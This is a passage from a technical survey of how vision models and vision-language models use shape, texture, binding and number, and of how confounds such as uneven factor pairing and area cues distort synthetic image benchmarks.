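In the cue-conflict images, the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested how much this affects the result. They covered the background with a white mask and increased its opacity in steps, from invisible to solid white. They also replaced the naming task with one closer to the experiments on children. Each trial had a reference image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. A trial counted as a shape decision if the model's features for the reference image were more similar to those for the shape match than to those for the texture match. This method counts every trial, and a model without a preference scores 50%.

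With the original background, ResNet-50 chose the shape match in only 2% of trials, an even stronger texture bias than in the original test. With a white background, it chose the shape match slightly more often than the texture match. The vision transformers, including CLIP, rose to between 70% and 80% shape matches, as did a convolutional network trained on video from a camera worn by a young child. The supervised models showed a similar pattern on the original naming task, so the change of task doesn't explain the increase.

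However, the mask both removes the texture around the object and gives the object a sharp outline against white, and either change could raise the score. The shape match was also made from the same source picture as the reference image, so their outlines coincided exactly. Even an untrained ResNet-50 had a fairly strong shape bias in this test, which suggests that overlapping pixels contributed.

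To check this, Tartaglini and colleagues placed the objects at random positions and varied their size. All the models still preferred shape, although their scores varied more. When the objects were aligned, the models chose the shape match in 90% to 100% of trials at the smallest size, but in 60% to 100% at the largest. One explanation they offer is that larger objects show more of their texture. A strong shape bias for small objects may therefore mean only that there was little texture to recognise.

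The last experiment used 16 simple shapes that don't belong to any familiar category, filled with 16 textures. The preference for shape was weaker, and for the largest objects some models preferred texture. But at random positions the untrained ResNet-50 now scored about 50%, and the trained ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and CLIP all scored higher than untrained networks of the same design. This is better evidence that training had made the models more sensitive to shape, because neither overlapping pixels nor familiar objects could have raised their scores.

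An older result limits how much the background can explain. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture from another class and left the background empty, the networks still favoured texture. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that filling a silhouette with a piece of another picture erases the object's inner contours, whereas style transfer preserves some of them. If they are right, ResNet-50 prefers texture to a silhouette alone, but slightly prefers a silhouette with inner contours to texture. The cue it prefers then depends on how much of the shape the designer leaves in the image.

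### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) gives three objections to the cue-conflict test. The texture pictures also contain colours and pieces of contour, so a model can choose the texture's class without relying on texture. The texture fills the whole image, while the shape fills only part of it. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

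They instead weakened one cue in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained, using 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 classes. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local contours. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduced the texture, and conversion to greyscale removed the colour. Twenty people classified the same images by clicking on words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

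| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

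ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy with much of the texture removed, but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two rows for ResNet-50 are for the same architecture, but longer training with more varied image alterations raised the figure for the finer shuffle from 28% to 62%. This fits the earlier finding that training on repainted pictures raised the shape bias.

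The comparison between texture and local shape is less reliable because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might have lowered accuracy much further. The shuffle also creates false edges where unrelated pieces meet and breaks up the arrangement of parts along with the local contours. The researchers acknowledge that neither cue can be fully isolated and that the alterations may have side effects.

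The two tests also measure different things. The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. Keeping 80% of its accuracy on smoothed images shows that ResNet-50 can usually classify images with less texture. A network that normally uses texture might switch to shape when the texture is smoothed away, just as a VLM can switch routes when researchers block one of them, so it can favour texture in the cue-conflict test and still lose little accuracy on smoothed images.

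How much a network relies on shape also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained other ResNet-50 networks on medical and aerial images. The medical networks depended more on colour and the aerial ones more on texture, which makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas. A network's reliance on shape in photographs of everyday objects is therefore a poor guide to what it relies on in other kinds of image.

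### The same pieces in a different order

A shuffled photograph can't show whether a network uses the arrangement of the parts, because a single piece may contain a whole face. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by using pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces form a wolf in one order, for example, and an elephant in another.

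A diffusion model produces both images together. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the current picture, guided by a description of one animal. The program then rearranges the pieces, and the model estimates the noise again, guided by a description of the other animal. The program puts the second estimate back into the original order, combines it with the first and removes some of the noise. After many steps, the picture fits one description as it is and the other when rearranged. The main set has 72 pairs, covering nine kinds of animal.

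The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which the model names both animals correctly:

*CSS = (number of pairs with both images correct) / (number of pairs)*

Random guessing among nine animals gets both images in a pair right 1/81 of the time, or about 1.2%. The test counts pairs because a model that ignores the order of the pieces has to give both images the same answer. Such a model could get half of the individual images right but would still score 0% on pairs.

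Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models. A supervised ViT-B/16 scored 23.6% and a SigLIP model of the same size scored 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same (76.4% and 75.0%). ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The highest scores came from DINOv2 and from transformers trained on captioned images, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. Repeating the test with 1,440 pairs gave nearly the same ranking, so the small number of pairs in the original test is not a serious problem.

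Training on repainted pictures had little effect on this score, even though it greatly raised the shape bias. One explanation is that such training teaches a network to ignore texture without teaching it to combine distant parts. The masked backgrounds point the same way. Doshi and colleagues repeated the masking experiment on their 86 models and found that a plain background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. They used a corrected version of the score:

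*corrected shape bias = √(S / (S + T)) × √(S / N)*

where *N* is the total number of images. For models A and B in the example above, it gives 0.22 and 0.32. The correction penalises both for recognising few shapes, but model B still scores higher merely because it is worse at textures.

A high configural score is good evidence that a model uses more than a collection of separate pieces, but a low score is harder to interpret. A model that names half of the individual images correctly could score 0% if it always gets exactly one image in each pair right, 25% if its successes are independent, or 50% if it gets either both or neither. The images also imitate paintings in black on grey, which may be more familiar to models trained on pictures from the web than to models trained on ImageNet. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models could recognise individual anagram images. That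 rules out a complete failure on paintings, but a moderate loss of accuracy would still lower the score.

A model might also use small features where two pieces meet, since these differ between the two orders. BagNets, which classify images from squares at most 33 pixels wide, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, although they reach 41% to 61% on ImageNet. This is good evidence against a solution based on tiny features at the seams. But each piece of an anagram is 64 pixels wide, so the result is not evidence against a solution that uses two neighbouring pieces, such as an eye next to an ear.

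Experiments inside the models support the idea that longer distances matter. In DINOv2, restricting each patch to information from patches at most one or two steps away, one layer at a time, greatly lowered the score when done in the middle layers. Allowing only information from more distant patches had little effect. Versions of ViT-B/16 with rotary position encoding scored about 51%, compared with 23.6% for the version with a learned position code added to each patch. If the versions were otherwise trained alike, a better code for relative position also helps a model recognise shape.

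In some models, the features reflect an image's pieces in early layers and its whole shape in later ones. Doshi and colleagues compared pairs of images that show different animals made from the same pieces with pairs that show the same animal made from different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, shared pieces made the features more similar. By the last layers, similarity depended only on the animal. In ResNet-50, the pairs with the same pieces were the most similar at every layer.

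### Shapes made of scenery

IllusionBench tests arrangement at a larger scale. Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used a diffusion model to produce scenes whose contents form a hidden shape. The houses of a medieval village, for instance, might together form the shape of an animal. They gave the diffusion model a black-and-white picture of the shape and a description of the scene. Each shape appears in 11 kinds of scene, so a vision model can't identify the shape from the scenery alone.

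The benchmark has three parts: everyday objects, company logos and icons. People recognised between 95.6% and 97.2% of the shapes. Most of the VLMs tested named the shape in only 10% to 30% of the images, although the researchers used only shapes that the model could name in the plain black-and-white version. Nearly all the models were better at naming the scene than the shape. GPT-4o had the highest scores for shape on all three parts.

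The gap between people and models is probably exaggerated, because the people received instructions and worked examples. Hemmat and colleagues advise against a direct comparison. Including four or more worked examples in the prompt did not reliably help the VLMs, but examples that a model can't use are not equivalent to training. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current VLMs would do.

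The experiments with CLIP test more directly what the features encode. The researchers trained classifiers on objects in five kinds of scene, such as forests and clouds, and tested them on other pictures of the same 16 classes in six new kinds of scene. A linear probe on the frozen features reached 22.4%, compared with 6.3% for guessing. When the researchers trained the whole model, accuracy rose to 73.0%. CLIP's architecture can therefore support this kind of recognition, but its original features encoded the hidden shape only weakly, at least in a form that a linear probe could transfer to new scenes.

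### Which side of the edge is the object?

All these tests require a model to recognise or compare objects. A model could also use shape earlier, to separate an object from its background. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests this on 25 models. For each one, the researchers trained a linear probe to classify image patches as part of the object (the figure) or the background (the ground). They used photographs with one main object for training and left out patches that contained both figure and ground.

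They then tested the probes on the same kind of photograph, but with the object and background each filled with a random texture or colour. A probe that relied on fur or grass should fail on these images. For several models, accuracy didn't fall. Most models trained to classify ImageNet objects lost accuracy, mainly on the plain colours, but they still did better than a rule based only on where objects usually appear in photographs.

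The filled images still contain a visible border between two textures or colours, so texture can help a model find the edge, but it can't indicate which side is the object. Size and location might, since objects are often near the centre. The researchers therefore generated further images in which simple rules based on size and location work badly and a single property of the shape distinguishes the two sides.

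| Property of the figure | Test image | Result for the probes trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounded by the other region | A random closed shape | Strong preference, often near-perfect accuracy |
| Convex | Two regions separated by a curved line | Clear preference in most models |
| Parallel edges | Stripes of constant width | Some preference, but simple rules do about as well |
| Symmetrical | Symmetrical and asymmetrical columns | No clear preference |

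When the researchers trained new probes directly on the images with columns, accuracy rose substantially, so the models do encode symmetry. But the direction in the features that separates objects from backgrounds in photographs doesn't depend on it. Probes on early layers did better than chance on photographs but not on the generated images, so they had probably learned something that merely accompanies objects in photographs. Probes on the middle layers did best.

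*I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) examines an even more local property, whether a contour continues smoothly from one patch to the next. The images show two identical blobs of a single colour, 5 to 12 pixels apart. A probe receives the features *x* and *y* of two patches and estimates the probability that they belong to the same blob:

*P(same) = σ(x W yᵀ + b)*

The matrix *W* contains the learned weights, and *σ* converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe on intact blobs and also tested it on blobs whose patches they had rotated or shuffled. These versions keep each blob's colour and overall location but break its outline.

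Across seven vision transformers, the probe's best accuracy at identifying which patches belong together was between 90.4% and 99.0% for intact blobs and between 81.3% and 87.3% for scrambled ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. Most of this information therefore survives without a continuous outline, and continuity adds roughly 6 to 12 percentage points. That range may overstate the effect of continuity, because the probe was trained only on intact blobs and could have failed on the scrambled ones partly because they were unfamiliar.

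A further experiment measured attention directly instead of using the probe. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which determine how much information each patch takes from the others. Tartaglini and Lepori moved one patch on the edge of a blob in and out of line with its neighbours. As a control, they rotated the patch, which kept its pixels the same but broke the curve. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, directed far more attention to the patch when it completed the curve, and the attention declined as the patch moved out of line. The heads that responded most strongly to blobs also tended to respond most strongly to open curves and to objects in photographs.

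It is less certain whether the models use these heads to group patches. Disabling five of them usually reduced the probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones, and more selectively than disabling random heads. But the effect was clear only in some layers, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

A model can therefore follow an outline from patch to patch without using the arrangement of the parts to name the object. In the continuity test, the probe for a supervised ViT-B/16 classified 95.5% of patch pairs in intact blobs correctly, but the supervised ViT-B/16 in the anagram test named both animals in only 23.6% of pairs. The weights may not have been the same, and the tasks differ in difficulty, but the two results are compatible. The studies agree that training strongly affects how models use shape, and that conventionally trained ResNet-50 networks depend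 heavily on small details. The 2018 and 2025 studies disagree about whether those details count as texture or as local shape, and the images used so far don't separate the two cleanly enough to settle it.

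## What changes when a scene holds several objects?

Suppose one image shows a red circle and a blue square, and another shows a blue circle and a red square. The images contain the same colours and shapes, and differ only in which colour belongs to which shape. Keeping track of this is called binding. A test with one object per image can't measure binding, because the colour could belong to only one shape.

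### Two scenes with the same features

Imagine a model that represents an object by adding a vector for its colour to a vector for its shape, and a scene by adding up its objects. The two scenes then have the features

*(red + circle) + (blue + square)* and *(blue + circle) + (red + square)*

which are the same sum in a different order. In the simplest version, the features are four counts: red objects, blue objects, circles and squares. Both scenes give 1, 1, 1, 1. A probe for red needs only the first number, a probe for circles needs only the third, and both are right about every image. But no probe of any kind could tell the two scenes apart, because it would receive identical inputs.

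A fifth feature that counts red circles would separate them, since it is 1 for the first scene and 0 for the second. With six colours and six shapes, covering every combination takes 36 such features. A model can also keep each object's features separate by storing them in different locations. In a vision transformer, the patches on the left can encode "red" and "circle" while those on the right encode "blue" and "square". Averaging the patches before fitting a probe removes this separation and brings back the ambiguous sum.

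Whether a task requires binding depends on the images. A model that answers "Is there a red circle?" by checking separately for red and for circles is wrong only when an image contains red and a circle but no red circle. If one image in ten is like this, the model scores 90% without binding color to shape.

### Searching for a purple heart

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) uses a search task with near-misses, which are distractors that have either the target's colour or its shape. Each image contains 2 to 40 distractors, drawn from 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes, and the model has to answer whether a target, such as a purple heart, is present. Half the images contain the target. The share of distractors that are near-misses ranges from none to all. When all of them are, an image without a purple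 heart contains other purple shapes and hearts in other colours.

The researchers tested three VLMs: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. To predict which images would cause errors, they estimated a "concept vector" for each of the 36 combinations from separate images that showed only one object. For the red square, they drew it at 81 positions, averaged the relevant tokens from the vision encoder, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1:

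*v_c = (μ_c − μ) / ‖μ_c − μ‖*

The similarity of two combinations is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Combinations that shared a colour or a shape were more similar than those that shared neither, and the similarity hardly depended on which colour or shape they shared.

Savietto and colleagues sorted the search images into bins by the highest similarity between the target and any distractor, then computed the accuracy in each bin. Accuracy fell as similarity rose, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 for images with the target and between −0.69 and −0.88 for images without it. When distractors were similar to the target, the models both missed targets and reported ones that were absent.

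These correlations overstate how predictable single images are, because averaging within bins removes most of the noise. The similarity mainly reflects whether a distractor shares the target's colour or shape, which the generator sets directly. The proportion of these near-misses might predict the errors equally well without any measurement inside the model, but the search experiment doesn't compare the two predictors. The number of objects is a less likely explanation, because every image except those with two distractors contains four different combinations, however many copies it shows.

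A second task does compare the concept vectors with a simpler measure, distance in hue. The models had to pick which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest to a query colour. The similarity of the concept vectors correlated with the models' confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance in hue. This is better evidence that the geometry adds something, though hue is a crude measure of how different two colours look. The two measures predicted the models' choices about equally well.

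Savietto and colleagues also changed the features to see whether the answers would follow. To turn object A into object B, they replaced each token *h* with

*h′ = h − (h·v_A) v_A + (h·v_A) v_B*

which removes the part of the token that points along A's vector and adds the same amount along B's. A change counted as a success only if the model then reported B, no longer reported A, and still reported a third object, C. This worked in 78% of cases for Qwen, 75% for Gemma and 36% for InternVL. With vectors taken from trained probes instead of averages, it worked in at most 2%, although those probes had detected the combinations with 98% to 99.9% accuracy on new images. The comparison is not quite clean, because the probes learned from crowded scenes and the averages came from single objects.

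These successes are good evidence that the models use the vectors, but success doesn't require binding. C never shares a colour or shape with A or B. If A is a red square, B a blue triangle and C a yellow circle, an intervention that turned every red object blue and every square into a triangle would pass all three checks. A stricter test would put a red circle in the scene and check that it stays red.

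### Matching an arrangement when the colours change

Chung and Kim used their pictures of two shapes side by side to test whether 26 vision encoders bind shape to position. If the query image shows a red circle on the left and a green square on the right, the candidates might be:

| Candidate | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | blue circle | yellow square |
| Swapped | square | circle |
| Swapped, different colours | square | circle |
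| Repeated shape | circle | circle |

The correct candidate never shares a colour with the query, so matching colours can't identify it. The encoder's answer is the candidate whose features have the highest cosine similarity to the query's, with no trained probe.

Over 500 trials, Barlow Twins scored 44.6% and VICReg 43.6%. Both are convolutional networks trained on images alone, with an objective that discourages features from duplicating one another. SwAV scored 34.0%, the best DINOv2 model 30.2%, and the three CLIP models between 12.6% and 13.8%. Chung and Kim compare these scores with a chance level of 25%.

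That baseline is too low for a test of binding. An encoder that registers which shapes are present, but not where, can reject the candidate with two circles and guess among the other three, which gives 33%. Only Barlow Twins and VICReg clearly beat this. Of the 26 encoders, 18 scored below 20%, which is too low for guessing, so something must have drawn them to the wrong candidates, possibly colour. Chung and Kim state that the correct candidate shares no colours with the query, but they don't state this for the distractors.

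As a control, the researchers tested whether the encoders could identify when two images had the same shapes in the same places, again with different colours. In half of the 500 pairs, the arrangement was the same. In the others, either the two shapes had swapped places or the left one had become a different shape. The researchers classed a pair as the same if its cosine distance was below a threshold, which they set to the value that worked best for each encoder.

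Five encoders scored exactly 75.0%, including Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV. An encoder would get this score if it judged every "same" pair correctly and noticed every changed shape but no swaps. The control may therefore have measured sensitivity to which shapes are present. All the CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP models scored 50%, so no threshold on their similarities did better than chance.

If an encoder adds up its objects, information about a shape swap is available in both this control and the binding task when the swap changes the sum, and in neither when it doesn't. So Chung and Kim's argument that such an encoder could pass the control perfectly and still fail the binding task doesn't follow.

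The study's main claim is that a model's binding score is better predicted by how its features respond to small changes in the image than by how evenly they spread out. A measure of this response had a correlation of 0.69 with the binding score, while common measures of spread had almost none (0.10 and 0.11 for the two global ones). The response measure is *(Σσ)² / Σσ²*, where each *σ* is the strength of the response in one direction, so four equal responses give 4 and a single response gives 1. However, the three encoders with the highest binding scores are also the only ResNet-50s in the set, and they have the highest values on this measure. Leaving them out lowers the correlation to about 0.46.

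As with chair orientation in AlexNet's last layers, a low score in a similarity test doesn't mean the features lack the information. Chung and Kim also make this point.

### Why counting needs several sets of images

A model can give the right number of objects without counting them, because other properties of the image change with the number. Ten dots cover twice the area of five dots of the same size, and on the same canvas they are also closer together.

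The obvious remedy is to keep the total area constant by shrinking the dots. But *n* dots of radius *r* cover an area of *A = nπr²*, so with *A* fixed the radius has to be

*r = √(A / πn)*

which falls as 1 over the square root of the count. Four dots of radius 24 cover as much as 16 dots of radius 12, and a model can now read the count from the size of a single dot. Total edge length, *2πrn*, still rises with the count as well. The designer could fix that instead, but then the radius falls even faster and the total area shrinks.

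The table gives values for 4, 9 and 16 dots in three image sets, each of which holds one property fixed. The nine-dot image is the same in all three sets. The last two columns give the counts produced by two shortcuts that work perfectly in the first set. One divides the total area by 804 pixels, the area of a dot with a radius of 16 pixels, and the other divides the total edge length by 100.5 pixels, the circumference of that dot.

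| Held fixed | Radius | Total area | Answer from area | Answer from edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot size | 16, 16, 16 | 3,217, 7,238, 12,868 | 4, 9, 16 | 4, 9, 16 |
| Total area | 24, 16, 12 | 7,238, 7,238, 7,238 | 9, 9, 9 | 6, 9, 12 |
| Total edge length | 36, 16, 9 | 16,286, 7,238, 4,072 | 20, 9, 5 | 9, 9, 9 |

No single set rules out every shortcut, because fixing either the radius or the total area makes the other vary with the count. Researchers who study number perception in people and animals have the same problem and combine several sets. A model that uses number should do equally well in all three sets, whereas one that uses area should fail in the second and get the order backwards in the third. Researchers therefore have to report scores for each set separately. They can also fit a probe for the count on one set and test it on the others.

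Spacing poses a similar problem. In a square grid that fills a canvas 768 pixels wide, neighbouring dots are 384 pixels apart when there are four and 192 when there are 16. If the designer keeps the spacing at 192, the group grows from about 384 to 768 pixels across, so the count can be inferred from the group's width. Making each of the three sets above with both kinds of spacing gives six sets.

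Recent studies of VLMs are less thorough. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) trains probes to predict the number of objects from a model's features, using images of one to nine objects that are all the same size. Total coloured area therefore increases with the number of objects. A probe could do well by reading that area, so its success is weak evidence that the features encode number.

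In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) also used black dots of a single size, with a radius of 14 pixels, in their main set, but they added several smaller sets that can expose shortcuts. In one, the dots have a radius of 6 pixels, so 60 of them cover about as much area as 11 of the usual ones. In another, the model has to count red dots among an equal number of blue ones, so a rule based on the total area of the dots would give twice the right answer. They also varied the layout, because a model could count a full grid by multiplying rows by columns, which fails when the grid has holes.

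### How well do VLMs count?

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested VLMs on seven basic tasks with simple shapes, such as spotting overlapping lines or circles, and found that the models struggled. With a generator, researchers can make such a task as hard as they like. For example, two circles of radius 40 pixels overlap by 2 pixels when their centres are 78 pixels apart, and have a gap of 2 pixels when the centres are 82 pixels apart. A model could encode both shapes and their approximate positions and still be unable to tell these images apart. The models in that study are now several generations old, so the result is not a guide to current ones.

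A year later, *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) used Blender to render chess and poker scenes. Each test varies one or two factors in a full factorial design. In the counting test, eight VLMs had to count the pieces on a chessboard. GPT-4.1 did best, with 94% accuracy for one to four pieces, 75% for five to nine and 54% for 10 to 21. The smallest model, a version of Gemma 3, scored 50%, 12% and 7% on the same ranges.

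The scores also depended on the prompt and the scene. With a prompt stating that this was not a real game, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes with up to five pieces. It tended to report slightly too many chess pieces on crowded boards but too few playing cards, by more than one card on average when there were 10 to 15. In a test with one to four objects at each of five levels of blur, both GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout overcounted more as the blur increased. Arnould and colleagues suggest that blurred pixels merge into what look like extra objects.

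Newer models differ widely in how many objects they can count reliably. Jia and colleagues tested nine of them on images with up to 60 dots (200 for the two strongest models) and on photographs with 8 to 80 objects, and scored only exact answers as correct. The "reliable range" in the table is the largest number of dots at which accuracy is still at least 80%, according to a fitted curve that is not allowed to rise as the number of dots increases.

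| Model | Dots | Reliable range (95% interval) | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 150 (100–200) | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 150 (50–200) | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 20 (6–50) | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 66% | 3 (3–20) | 22% |
| Grok 4.5 | 54% | 6 (6–15) | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52% | 6 (6–7) | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 7 (6–9) | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 7 (3–12) | 12% |
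| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36% | 7 (4–9) | 23% |

Some VLMs can therefore now count beyond a handful of simple objects, although most of these models still can't do so reliably. The dot scores come from 50 images per model, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the order in the middle of the table means little. GPT-5 mini was the only OpenAI model in the study.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the best models, is unlikely to have estimated the number from the black area. It can evidently locate individual objects, which it could not do from total area alone. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues let the models place a numbered tag on each object in an image. Across dots and photographs, a typical correct tag from Gemini 3.7 Flash was about one pixel from the object's centre on an image 768 pixels wide. GPT-5 mini's were about 31 pixels off, more than twice the radius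 of a dot. When the researchers secretly deleted one of Gemini 3.7 Flash's tags, it tagged the same object again in 84% of cases.

But accurate counts don't show that the vision encoder represents the number of dots. Even when the prompt asked only for a number, Gemini 3.7 Flash typically produced 480 tokens of hidden reasoning first, and 3,146 when there were 150 dots. It may have counted the dots one by one there. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 mini counted reliably only up to two dots, down from seven.

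## How do position, colour and background clutter distort the results?

A model can get the number of dots right by using their total area, and tests of shape and position can go wrong in similar ways, for four main reasons. The designer may pair the factor values unevenly, for example by putting most of the squares on the left. The drawing code may link two factors that are listed as separate settings, as when one texture makes objects larger. An object's colour may make it hard to see against the background. Background clutter adds extra edges and hides parts of the object's outline. The first two problems can give a high score to a model that ignores the target factor, while the last two more often give a low score to a model that would encode the factor in a clearer image.

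### Cues that match the answer too often

Suppose a set of images shows four shapes in four textures, and the test is about shape. If each shape always has its own texture, a model can name the shape from the texture alone. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one factor reveals about another. Naming one of four equally common shapes takes 2 bits. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, give a formula for *K* classes that each have their own texture. If the texture matches the class with probability *p*, and is otherwise equally likely to be any of the others, its information about the class is

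*I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p) / (K − 1))*

For four shapes and a match in 75% of the images, this is 2 − 0.31 − 0.90, or about 0.79 bits.

| Images in which the texture matches the shape | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 bits |
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 75% | 0.79 bits |
| 100% | 2 bits |

Texture gives no information about shape only when the two match in 25% of the images, as they would by chance. A set with no matches still leaves 0.42 bits, because each texture rules out one shape. The number of bits can also understate the problem, since at 0.79 bits, less than half the maximum, a rule that uses only texture is right 75% of the time.

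To measure the effect on probes, Park's team drew handwritten digits in ten textures. They trained linear probes to classify the digits from ten representations: features from seven pretrained networks, features from two untrained networks, and the raw pixels. In the matched test, texture and digit were correlated as they were in the probes' training images. In the conflict test, each digit had a texture associated with a different digit. The table gives averages over the ten representations.

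| Training images with matching texture | Mutual information | Matched test | Conflict test | Conflict images answered by texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 bits | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 0.13 bits | 76.6% | 56.8% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

The encoders were the same in every row and only the correlation in the images changed, so the 98.7% is not evidence that the features encode the digit. The 0.5% is not evidence against it either, because other probes on the same encoders reached 58.9%. A researcher who ran only the matched test would pick the worst probe as the best. The 0.5% is also far below the 10% expected from guessing, which is typical of a shortcut, because a probe that relies on texture is wrong on every conflict image.

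When Park and colleagues degraded the images but left the texture perfectly predictive, the score on conflict images was still only 3.8%. Colour was not the cause either, since accuracy on conflict images fell from 81.4% with chance-level matching to 2.6% with perfect matching in a version with four classes and greyscale textures. When the team laid textures over small photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy on conflict images showed a similar fall, from 56.9% to 11.4%, and even with the faintest overlay it fell from 70.4% to 28.2%. The team planted these cues, so the study doesn't measure how common such correlations are in ordinary datasets.

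The same problem can arise when the target is a number. To test methods for removing bias, *DISCO* (2025) uses dSprites-style images in which the target *y* determines the object's vertical position. The horizontal position *x* is a confound because *y* equals *x²* plus noise. With the paper's distribution of *x*, a linear fit on *x* alone explains about 81% of the variance in *y*. A probe could therefore reach an *R²* of 0.8 without recovering anything about vertical position.

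Leaving combinations of properties out of the training data also creates correlations between those properties. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) leaves squares out of the right half of its dSprites training images, to test whether a model can handle squares there later. The half an object is in then gives about 0.17 bits of information about its shape, if the remaining combinations are equally common.

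A designer can check for uneven pairing before running any model by computing the mutual information between the target factor and each other factor in the list of settings. In small image sets, even independent factors give positive values by chance. Two independent factors with four values each give about 0.06 bits in 100 images, so only clearly larger values are a warning.

### How many exceptions does a model need?

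Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021), in *DiagViB-6*, tested which image factors networks use as shortcuts when trained to predict another factor. Their generator draws one handwritten digit on a grey background and sets its position, hue, lightness, size, texture and shape (which digit it is). In each experiment, a network learned to predict one factor while a second factor matched it perfectly. The test used combinations that had not appeared in training. Each factor had three possible values, so guessing would score 33%, and a score near 0% meant that the network had relied on the second factor instead.

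In *DiagViB-6*, ResNet-18 used position as a shortcut when it was supposed to predict any of the other five factors, but it never used texture as one. The probes in Park and colleagues' study, by contrast, relied almost entirely on texture. Texture was harder to learn in *DiagViB-6*, where the network predicted it with only 62% accuracy even without a confound, compared with at least 99% for every other factor. In Park and colleagues' study, the probes could easily decode texture from every type of feature. Which confound distorts the results therefore depends on how easy each factor is to decode from the particular images, so a designer can't rely on a general ranking.

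Pretraining also changed the ranking. When Eulig and colleagues trained only a final layer on the frozen features of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, the network used position as a shortcut less often. In some cases it relied on hue when it was supposed to predict position. The team suggests that ImageNet training produces features that partly ignore location.

A few exceptions were often enough to prevent the shortcut. With hue as the confound, ResNet-18 scored 0% on shape when every training image followed the pairing, and 98% when 5% of them (about 2,200 of 43,740) broke it. But 5% is not a general threshold, since the linear probes in the digit experiment above still scored only 38.3% on conflict images with 25% exceptions. One likely reason for the difference is that training a whole network can improve its features for shape, whereas a linear probe can only use existing features.

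The exceptions also have to cover every class. In one version, two of the digits appeared equally often in red and green, while the third was always blue. The networks recognised the third digit in red or green hardly any better than when each digit had its own colour in training, even though they could have learned from the first two digits that colour doesn't matter. Adding randomly chosen new combinations helped only partly. When hue was confounded with size, adding three of the six missing combinations to the training data raised accuracy on the other three from 1% to 53%.

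The safest remedy is to use every combination of the factors. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) places pictures of each of 33 ImageNet classes, including African elephant, black swan and submarine, on every background in the paper's set, such as water, snow and forest. The background then can't be used to predict the class. The objects still aren't equally visible, however, since a black swan stands out more on snow than in a dark forest.

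### A position shortcut that the averages hide

Analysing one factor at a time can miss a shortcut, even with a perfectly balanced test set. In a preprint proposing an audit for such faults, Sarkar trained a small convolutional network to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart. In the 30,000 dSprites training images, every square was in the left third, every ellipse in the middle and every heart on the right. The images also included only 5 of the 40 orientations. The network identified the shape correctly in every training image but in only 49.9% of balanced test images.

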